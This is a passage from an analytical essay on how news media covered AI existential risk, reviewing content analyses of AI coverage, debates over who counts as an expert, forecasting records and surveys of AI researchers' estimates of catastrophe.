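An article can pair a warner with a skeptic only if it mentions existential risk, so the share of articles that mention it is an upper limit on the share of pairings. The best estimate comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered English-language articles on AI from national news outlets in 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024, and obtained the full text of 42,853. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out the articles that reported negative effects of AI. There were 16,312 of these, and the model sorted the effects into categories:

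| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 of the 42,853 AI articles, or 2.8%, were in the existential category. Even if every one of them had set a warner against a skeptic, fewer than 3 in 100 AI articles would have included the pairing.

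The limit is approximate. Allaham and colleagues kept only categories in which the model found at least 70% of the items human coders had put there. If it missed 30% of the existential items, the limit rises to about 4%. The model also wrongly put some items in this and other categories, which would lower the limit. A bigger worry is that the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles it had located, largely because of paywalls and dead links. Paywalled newspapers may have written more about extinction than free sites did, but they would have needed to write several times as much to change the conclusion. The share also varied little with politics or place. It was 6.8% in left-leaning outlets and 9.1% in right-leaning ones, and about 9% in Europe and the Middle East.

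*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories, none of them specifically for existential risk. The closest, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", accounted for 20.0% of the US articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. But this category also includes problems such as chatbots with easily broken guardrails. Left-leaning US outlets wrote mainly about failures of that sort, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control. A fifth is therefore far too high an estimate of the share of coverage about existential risk.

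Human coders found even less of it in an earlier, quieter year. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) used three graduate students to code 208 articles from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, published from July 2021 to June 2022 with AI in the title or first paragraph. More than half discussed AI's shortcomings, and 90% focused on the present. Only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" almost never appeared. AI coverage in these papers had peaked in 2019 and did not surge again until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. None of the main pairings dates from the sampled year, so the sample gives a fair picture of AI news when celebrities weren't quarreling about AI but cannot show what coverage was like when they were.

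Headlines were much more alarming in early 2023. Roe and Perkins analyzed UK headlines from the first five months of that year and found that "impending danger" was the most common theme, with 248 headlines, or 37% (cited in Horváthová, 2025, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*). Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative* reports that 52% of AI coverage in British broadcasting used alarmist terms. Its examples of such terms include both "apocalypse" and "jobs on the line", so the figure mixes extinction with unemployment. Neither figure measures pairing, since a one-sided story can be just as alarmist.

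### Who appeared in AI stories

Other studies counted the people in AI news. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford analyzed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK outlets. According to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from academia, and 12% of the articles mentioned Musk. The team also found, without giving a figure, that journalists and commentators rarely acknowledged the continuing debates about AI's potential effects. This is evidence against habitual pairing, since pairing a warner with a skeptic acknowledges a debate, even if it represents the debate badly.

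The Reuters Institute's follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), searched 34 UK and 80 US news outlets from September 1980 to September 2019 for the names of the 150 most-cited AI scholars in each country, based on Google Scholar profiles. Ten people received 76.9% of the UK mentions, and ten received 70% of the US mentions. More than half of the scholars in each country had none. Scholars with ties to industry were 16% of the sample but received 64.8% of the mentions, while a scholar's citation count had no statistically significant relation to how often they were in the news.

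Reporters who spoke to the Reuters Institute explained how so few people came to dominate coverage. One said that when journalists find someone well-spoken with "a plausible manner", they stick with that person, perhaps for too long. Some admitted to taking quotes from other outlets' articles or from press releases. Both habits would make it easy for a pairing to recur after one newsroom had used it. But they also produce plenty of stories that quote one familiar person and no opponent, and the researchers did not record which names appeared together.

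*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) described a similar concentration in Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021. Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a few politicians and technology leaders, including Musk and Zuckerberg, appeared more often than Bengio, Hinton and two other frequently quoted Canadian experts. The most-cited critic, Hawking, was mentioned just 71 times.

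The last figure depends heavily on how the researchers labeled people. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014 and appeared far more often than Hawking, so they evidently did not count him as a critic. They treated Bengio and Hinton as advocates of AI, which was reasonable for those years, but a coder who applied the same labels to articles from late 2023 would mislabel both men. In the full French-language report, *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues explain that they interviewed 14 journalists and used two automated methods, one that recognizes names in text and one that groups articles by topic. Neither automated method detects what a person argues. They also found that almost 45% of the French-language coverage ran in the business pages, where a reporter has little reason to ask whether AI will end humanity.

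In early 2024 the *New York Times* still relied heavily on industry sources in its AI coverage. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, audited a sample of the paper's AI articles from January to March of that year and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Experts from elsewhere appeared less often, usually as skeptics or contrarians regardless of what they had argued. "Skeptic" here means someone who doubts the industry's claims about its products. Such a person might well fear advanced AI, so quoting one alongside an industry source does not necessarily pair a warner with a skeptic. Barakat also found that the paper tended to cast heroes and villains, as in Anthropic against OpenAI, the United States against China, and humans against machines. Reporters evidently liked a two-sided conflict, but none of these examples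 is between warners and skeptics.

Other researchers saw a conflict with more participants. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes their conclusion that coverage in all three papers described power struggles among governments, corporations, experts and citizens. Existential fears appeared, often through comparisons with nuclear weapons, but as one part of a larger drama. Dandurand and colleagues went further for Canada, calling AI a "cold controversy" in the title of another article, *Freezing out* (2023). The phrase suggests that Canadian coverage was not built on fights between famous people.

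### Why frequent names do not show pairings

Musk and Zuckerberg could both be among the most-mentioned people in AI news, and disagree about AI, without reporters often pairing them. Suppose Musk appears in 12% of articles, as in the UK study, and Zuckerberg in 8%, a figure made up for the example. The share of articles that mention both men could be anything from zero to 8%.

Even an article that names both men does not necessarily pair them. Musk ran a company that makes self-driving cars, helped found OpenAI and started Neuralink, which develops connections between brains and computers. Zuckerberg ran one of the largest AI laboratories. A business story on who was hiring machine-learning researchers could easily name both without mentioning extinction.

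Vicsek and colleagues came closest to measuring pairing, because they recorded which kinds of sources appeared in the same article. Of their 208 articles, 52 cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 115 (55%) cited such people along with others, and 41 cited only others or nobody. Those others were not necessarily opponents, though. Of the 115 articles with both kinds of source, 46% emphasized AI's benefits, 32% emphasized its drawbacks, and only 22% had no dominant emphasis. In Boykoff and Boykoff's climate sample, by contrast, 53% of the articles gave both sides roughly equal attention. The comparison is loose, since AI's benefits and drawbacks are a different question from whether warming is man-made, but it doesn't suggest that AI news was even-handed by default.

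None of these content analyses coded whether a warner and a skeptic appeared in the same article. Two works on existential risk did not count such pairings either. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) gives a chronology of warnings by prestigious people outside the field from 2014 to 2018. For the blog post *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), Nerlich searched a news database on June 8, 2023, for articles that combined AI with the phrase "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, including about 200 in UK newspapers, which she surveyed informally.

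Most of the people Nerlich names are warners, including Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, Russell, Hinton and the astronomer Martin Rees, though Rees also said that human stupidity was the more likely danger. She describes the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, who thought "dumb-smart" programs could do great harm without being reflective at all, as apparently a lone voice in an increasingly alarmist discussion. Zuckerberg, Pinker and LeCun do not appear in her account. This suggests that a British newspaper was more likely to report a warning on its own than to match it with a famous dismissal. But her search phrase, "existential risk", favors that result because it is mainly the warners' vocabulary. Zuckerberg spoke of "doomsday scenarios" and LeCun of science fiction, so a story about either man's remarks would have come up only if the reporter also used the warners' term.

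### Why a few stories could outweigh the average

Computer scientists have long complained about coverage obsessed with killer robots. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen contrasts this complaint with the findings of Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 published studies and found that most research reports "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". He also cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has documented what she calls an "AI panic", in which some journalists put claims about extinction ahead of present harms. These accounts can all be right if the frightening stories were few but widely read.

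A content analysis normally counts each article once, so a brief item on a chip company counts as much as the BBC's report on Hawking. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI articles are pairings, and each draws 50 times as many readers as an ordinary article. The pairings would be 1% of the articles but account for about a third of all the reading. These numbers are invented, and none of these studies measured the real ones, but it is plausible that a dispute between celebrities would draw 50 times as many readers as a product announcement.

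Horváthová found in a pilot study of the UK press that a single event can dominate the headlines for several months. An average over three years hides such a burst, even though those may be the only months when many people read about the subject. The dated samples above all end by October 2024, so they also miss the coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

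### The coding that would settle it

A random sample of AI news would be an inefficient way to find pairings. If 2.8% of articles mention existential risk, a sample the size of Vicsek's would contain about six such articles, and perhaps one or two pairings. It would be better to sample only articles that mention the risk and to discard those with just a passing mention, which Horváthová found to be common. With 400 articles left, the estimated share of pairings would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The roughly 1,180 articles that Allaham and colleagues identified are a good starting point, but the sample would also need articles from paywalled newspapers and from the years before 2022.

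For each article, coders would need to record the following:

| Feature | What to record |
|---|---|
| Unit | One news article or broadcast item; reprints count once, with a note of how many outlets ran them |
| Question | What each person addresses: the chance of catastrophe, its timing, someone's motives, or policy |
| Sides | Warner, skeptic or another position, judged by that person's words in the item |
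| Origin | Whether the principals were already quarreling or the reporter found the opponent |
| Space | Words quoted or paraphrased for each side, or seconds of airtime |
| Order | Who has the headline, the first quote and the last word |
| Credibility | How the reporter describes each person's qualifications, and whose claims the reporter challenges |
| Expert opinion | No statement, a vague one such as "many experts", or a figure with a source |
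| Audience | Readers or viewers, where the outlet can supply them |

An item would count as a pairing if it included at least one warner and one skeptic on the same question. A pairing would have parity if neither side had more than, say, 60% of the words and if the order and descriptions did not clearly favor one side. The cutoff is arbitrary, so researchers should also publish the results for stricter and looser ones. They could then compare the share of pairings that had parity and no statement about expert opinion with the 53% from the climate study. That share would establish false balance only if expert opinion were lopsided.

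Coders would struggle with the BBC's report on Hawking. Carpenter's 58% of the quoted words is within the cutoff, but the order favored Hawking, and one coder might classify Carpenter as a skeptic and another as holding a third position. Two people would have to code the same articles independently and report how often they agreed beyond chance. Vicsek's coders generally scored above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but they were judging simpler things, such as whether an article mentioned a cost. If coders agreed much less about which side each person was on, that would be evidence that many of the famous opponents were not really opposed.

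## Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Whether equal coverage misrepresents expert opinion depends on whom a critic counts as an expert. In 2018, Oren Etzioni called worry about superintelligence a fringe view, counting AI scientists but not philosophers, social scientists or writers. Counting everyone who studies the dangers of AI for a living would give a different result.

The people in these stories had four kinds of standing. Some build AI systems. Some, such as Nick Bostrom, study AI risk, meaning how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Some are experts in another field, such as physics. Others get quoted because they are famous or own a company, neither of which in itself gives them any knowledge of AI. Many have more than one kind, and their interests can change from one interview to the next.

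| Who and when | Standing | Interest at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking, 2014 | Physics; fame | No evident stake in an AI company; spoke with the help of software that used a basic form of AI |
| Musk, 2014 to 2018 | Ownership; fame | Ran Tesla, which was developing self-driving cars; invested in the AI start-up Vicarious; later helped found OpenAI and started Neuralink |
| Zuckerberg, 2017 | Ownership; fame | Controlled Facebook, which had one of the largest AI laboratories |
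| Pinker, 2018 | Psychology and linguistics; fame | No evident stake in an AI company; had just published *Enlightenment Now*, a book that plays down such fears |
| LeCun, 2014 to 2023 | Building AI | Worked for Facebook, later Meta, as its leading AI scientist |
| LeCun, 2026 | Building AI | Chairs AMI Labs, whose world models are an alternative to the language models he criticizes |
| Bengio, 2015 to 2018 | Building AI | Ran a university laboratory; co-founded the start-up Element AI in 2016 |
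| Bengio, from 2023 | Building AI; increasingly, studying AI risk | University professor, with a growing commitment to safety research |
| Hinton, from May 2023 | Building AI; fame | Had just left Google after ten years |

None of the seven made his name by studying AI risk, and their interests don't divide them neatly into warners and skeptics. Zuckerberg and LeCun had an obvious commercial reason to reassure the public, but so did Musk, whose cars relied on AI. Musk could also gain from alarm. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, he argued that people would need an extra digital layer of intelligence in their brains to avoid becoming "house cats" to AI. His company Neuralink was developing that sort of product.

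A university researcher can have a vested interest too. In a March 2015 Popular Science article, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Bengio complained about "fear-mongering" that could turn away investors and students. He also feared that "crazy people" who believed the warnings might target researchers like him. The writer concluded that the field's most urgent task was "the branding challenge, not the technological one". Bengio may well have been sincere, but a public scare would have hurt his laboratory at the time.

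### The claim that real researchers know better

In May 2015, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described how the usual objection to warners had changed. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex, he recalled that when he took up the subject around 2007, people told him to come back when someone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Bill Gates, Hawking, Musk and hundreds of academics and investors said they were worried, the objection became that a few academics and businesspeople might believe such things, but real experts in the field never would.

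One article he was answering was Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Its writer questioned LeCun, Bengio, and the two founders of Vicarious, Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix. The writer had chosen them for their experience in machine learning, not their published opinions, and ran their answers with little editing.

The article argued that superintelligence would not appear suddenly or by accident, because researchers were still far from building a machine as intelligent as a mouse. LeCun added that intelligence is different from autonomy, so a very capable system need not act on its own. The writer also doubted Musk's inside knowledge. Musk had said that he invested in Vicarious to "keep an eye on" AI and that the leading companies recognized the danger, but Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence.

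That last point is weaker than it looks, because a company may ignore a real danger out of carelessness, which is what the warners were complaining about. The writer also concluded that AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future", but only four researchers had answered, two of them from the same start-up, and Bengio had not ruled out danger in the more distant future.

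Other outlets published similar stories. Sherman (2015) wrote one for Fortune that March, titled *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*. In October 2017, Fortune (2017) featured another unworried expert, Richard Socher, who had sold his AI company to Salesforce and was building his research into its products.

Alexander responded with a list of his own. To qualify, a researcher had to be a full professor with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a big company. They also had to have made several strong statements about extreme AI risk or a coming "singularity", when self-improving machines would far surpass human intelligence. He listed ten living people, plus Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, expected control and safety to become central to the field. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought the risks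 would start to matter in practice once AI passed human level, which he expected in the mid-2020s. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and reward, said that advanced AIs "will not be under our control".

The list disproves the claim that no real researcher was worried, but it can't show how many were, because Alexander went looking for people who took the idea seriously. Some of them were not warning anyone. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed the prospect of robots succeeding humanity. An editor could have used Murray Shanahan as either a warner or a skeptic. He was on the list because he thought superintelligent machines could be an existential threat as well as an opportunity, but after Hawking's warning, Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking* had presented him as one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook.

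Alexander worried that rival lists would make the field look split in two. He thought skeptics kept making two points that the leading warners accepted: human-level AI was a long way off, and demanding a ban on research was idiotic. LeCun himself had said that people should design precautions even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far away. The Week's *Bill Gates* quoted Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who did not expect people to lose control of AI, as a counterpoint to Gates. But Horvitz had also told NPR that even a small chance of such scenarios justified investing time and effort. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, concluded that there was less controversy than one might expect. She was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks and had reason to welcome that conclusion.

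The two camps could agree because the warners were asking only for a few bright people to work on the problem. In 2023, Bengio and Russell signed a letter calling for a pause, which was much closer to the bans that both camps had rejected in 2015.

A reader of Alexander's post objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, so it is no surprise that some AI researchers believe in it. Alexander replied that anyone who dismisses researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant has nobody left to trust. Another reader answered that both groups could be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically correct, but it undermines LeCun's authority as well as Russell's.

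### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how people without specialist knowledge can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence they might use:

1. the arguments each expert gives;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. credentials, and other experts' assessments of each person's competence;
4. interests and biases;
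5. track record.

Laypeople have difficulty judging experts by their arguments because they usually cannot check the technical premises. Goldman thought they could still notice when one expert keeps answering the other's points and the other never manages to reply. This is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though a practiced debater can create the same impression.

Agreement is worth less when experts copy one another. Suppose a layperson thinks an expert is twice as likely to believe in a danger if it is real as if it is not. Hearing that one such expert believes in it should double the odds that the danger is real. If a second expert agrees, the layperson should multiply the odds again by this ratio:

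P(second believes | first believes, danger real) ÷ P(second believes | first believes, danger not real)

If the second expert investigated independently, the ratio might again be 2, so the two together would multiply the odds by four. If the second expert is just as likely to follow the first whether or not the danger is real, the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. LeCun's complaint that effective altruism shaped the mood inside AI companies implies that the ratio there is close to 1. The same caution applies to skeptics. Alexander noted that articles kept quoting the same few, so ten stories can contain only two people's opinions.

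To show how much interests matter, Goldman cited research on studies of new cancer drugs. Studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies funded by drug companies. He thought track record might be the best evidence, because laypeople can often check predictions they couldn't have made themselves. For example, anyone in the right place can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

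By these tests, a layperson in 2018 had little reason to prefer Musk or Pinker. Musk did better on the difference between narrow and general AI, but their debate consisted of only a podcast remark and a tweet. Neither man had credentials in AI, though Pinker's knowledge of the mind has some bearing on whether an intelligent system would want power. Each had AI researchers on his side, such as Russell for Musk and Etzioni for Pinker. Pinker had less money at stake. Musk also had a poor record on timing. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. A reporter who gave the two men equal credibility treated both fairly, but a source who knew more about AI than either of them would have served readers better.

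Hinton and LeCun are harder to rank as experts. They shared a Turing Award, and both worked on neural networks for decades when many researchers had given up on them, so both have an impressive record of seeing what would work. Their later predictions are less impressive. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2025. In 2022 LeCun said that even a vastly larger language model would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions about that example.

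LeCun has had the more obvious interests, first as an employee of Meta and now as chairman of a company that benefits if customers think today's language models are limited. Hinton said he left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. But LeCun's views changed little after he left Meta, so his employer probably does not explain them.

Hinton has the stronger argument on one point. LeCun's remark about testosterone answers the fear that machines will crave power, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on their craving it. LeCun's newer appeal to competent engineering does address Hinton's argument, but a layperson can't judge whether the engineers will succeed.

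Bengio's support for Hinton counts for more than most because he used to disagree. In *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, Bennington (2020) argues that an expert's change of mind can add weight to their view, provided the change seems based on evidence rather than bias. He gives Richard Muller as a likely example, a physicist and former climate skeptic who came to accept that humans were the main cause of warming. Bennington also warns that a desire for attention can make an expert adopt a startling view. Hinton and Bengio were already famous in their field, and both changed their minds as language models were improving quickly. That progress is good evidence that powerful AI may come soon, but much weaker evidence that people would lose control of it. They were also reacting to the same systems at about the same time, so their changes of mind were not fully independent.

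Taken together, the tests favor Hinton slightly. They come nowhere near justifying a report that treats LeCun as a crank.

### Are builders good forecasters?

Goldman's tests may overstate Hinton's and LeCun's expertise on AI risk equally, since designing a neural network and predicting its effects on the world are different skills. Russell, quoted in Slate Star Codex, recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford confidently ruled out ever finding a practical way to extract atomic energy. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford knew as much about the atom as anyone and was still wrong. But Szilard was a physicist too, so a newspaper that ignored physicists would have missed Szilard's correction as well as Rutherford's false reassurance.

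People who build AI often know little of the literature on AI risk. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. It is the idea, which Hinton's argument relies on, that systems with very different goals would seek similar things, such as self-preservation. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with these concepts, while the safety researchers knew somewhat less about machine learning.

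Only 10% of the people Severin Field emailed took part, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from his own fellowship program. It is also unclear whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people read more about them.

Forecasting records provide a more direct test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The experts had given that an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

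Knowing about AI helped, although both groups underestimated AI. Across all 38 questions that now have answers, including some on subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. More importantly, people's accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to how likely they thought a global catastrophe was.

The institute now surveys a larger group that includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. Company leaders have generally expected faster progress than this panel, predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Leaders see unreleased systems but also need investors, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether their forecasts reflect knowledge or salesmanship. Experts do not always expect faster progress than generalists. By spring 2026, superforecasters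 expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). However, LEAP's experts include economists and policy staff, so this comparison does not isolate the views of people who build AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that nobody has shown skill at estimating the chance of extinction from AI. There are no similar past events to learn from, and a forecaster's record on ordinary events reveals almost nothing about whether they exaggerate the chance of very rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who does too but never gives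 a figure below 1%. A standard scoring method would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. They also suspect AI researchers of a bias toward high estimates, because the field attracts people who believe AI can change the world. By the same argument about track records, nobody can justify a confident estimate of zero.

AI Impacts gives three reasons to care what prominent AI developers think: they often understand the technology best, they may have access to the newest systems, and they often make the decisions that steer the industry. The third reason holds even if their forecasts are poor, because the public has reason to know when the head of an AI company thinks his product could be catastrophic.

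In Goldman's strict sense, an expert must have many true beliefs about the subject, and nobody can yet check who has them about extinction from AI. His weaker sense covers anyone who knows the evidence well and knows what leading researchers make of it. People who build AI and people who study its risks can both qualify in this sense, though each group often lacks some of what the other knows. The fairest count of experts would therefore cover AI researchers in general and list risk specialists separately, since many of them chose the subject because it worried them. Hawking, Musk, Pinker and Zuckerberg would not appear in either group.

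## What surveys of AI researchers show

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni published the results of a one-question survey of experts in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Two years later, he called worry about superintelligence a fringe argument.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are researchers with long records of important work. The survey gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when they thought we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the wording of the question. Eighty fellows, or 41%, replied.

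| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he took the last two rows, 92.5% of the replies, as evidence that few experts believed AI was a threat.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that he had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell was himself one of the 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years", and he had been warning about AI for some time. Bostrom, too, thought that other researchers' dates for human-level AI were on the early side. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate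 change because its worst effects are decades off. They added that the same replies would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

Etzioni responded that November. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed with his critics that claims about AI risk need data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not answer the decisive objection, which is that predicting when superintelligence will arrive does not measure how dangerous it would be. At most, his survey shows that a quarter of the fellows who replied had no reason to fear superintelligence, because they thought it would never exist.

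Dafoe and Russell preferred an older survey that had asked about outcomes. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, including the 100 most-cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But "on balance bad" could mean something much milder than extinction. The most-cited researchers gave existential catastrophe an 8% chance, while all four groups together gave it 18%, according to the figures that Scott Alexander reproduced on Slate Star Codex. Alexander suspected that the other groups, which included people from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, were less typical of the field.

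### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences, or to a random sample of them, instead of hand-picking experts. Katja Grace has led its surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
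|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the team asked | 1,634 researchers at major AI conferences | Random half of the 2021 authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | About 20,000 authors from 2022 at five conferences and one journal |
| Replies | 352 (22%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
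| Share wanting society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The middle rows come from a question that all respondents received. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

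In 2023 each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. The basic version asked how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a way that was just as lasting and severe. The second version asked about the same outcomes, but as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a 100-year time limit to the basic version.

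| Question in 2023 | Replies | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the basic version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These questions include permanent disempowerment, so they match the definition of existential risk used here. The headlines of January 2024 mentioned only extinction, reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A respondent who answered 5% may have been thinking mostly of a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything.

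The second version produced higher numbers than the basic one, though it should have produced lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered the two versions, and a gap of four percentage points between groups of this size could be chance. The jump in the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference, since people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift in their answers can move the median from one round number to the next. The format made a bigger difference, with a mean of 9% when people had to divide 100% among five outcomes and 16% when they gave a single probability for the basic version.

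Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the mean chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell over those 14 months, which is another reason not to infer danger from expected dates as Etzioni did. The 2022 survey covered only two conferences, but the wider sample in 2023 probably does not explain the fall, because researchers from those two conferences answered much like everyone else that year.

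Concern varied little with where people worked or how senior they were. The median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both universities and industry. The median was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% for Europe and North America. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 59% of those with 1,000 or more citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field.

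Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2016, 39% called this an important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only about 8% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems. Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, found it odd that so many experts accepted the argument and so few felt any urgency. By 2023, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important, but most still did not think it deserved work today ahead of other problems.

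Some other surveys found less concern. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022 another team asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed while 64% disagreed. The question included catastrophes less severe than extinction, but a person who would give such an event a 5% chance may well disagree that it is "plausible". The 327 people who replied were about 5% of the researchers the survey was meant to represent.

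### Did worried researchers reply more often?

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, so its figures could be wrong if people who worry about AI were more willing to take part. A commenter called lilly raised this under Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), noting that leading medical journals want response rates above 60%. Paul Christiano replied with an estimate of how large the error could be.

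His reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Let *s* be the share of respondents who are concerned, and let *r* be how many times likelier a concerned researcher was to reply than an unconcerned one. The share of concerned people among all the researchers invited is then:

*s* ÷ (*s* + *r* × (1 − *s*))

Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply as unconcerned ones, the true share would be 18%. If they were 1.5 times as likely, it would be 31%, and if unconcerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely to reply, it would be 50%. Christiano thought a factor of three was implausible and 1.5 was about the most to expect, because that was roughly the largest difference in response rates the team had found between groups such as academics and people in industry. Those groups were not defined by their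 opinions about risk, though, so 1.5 is an educated guess.

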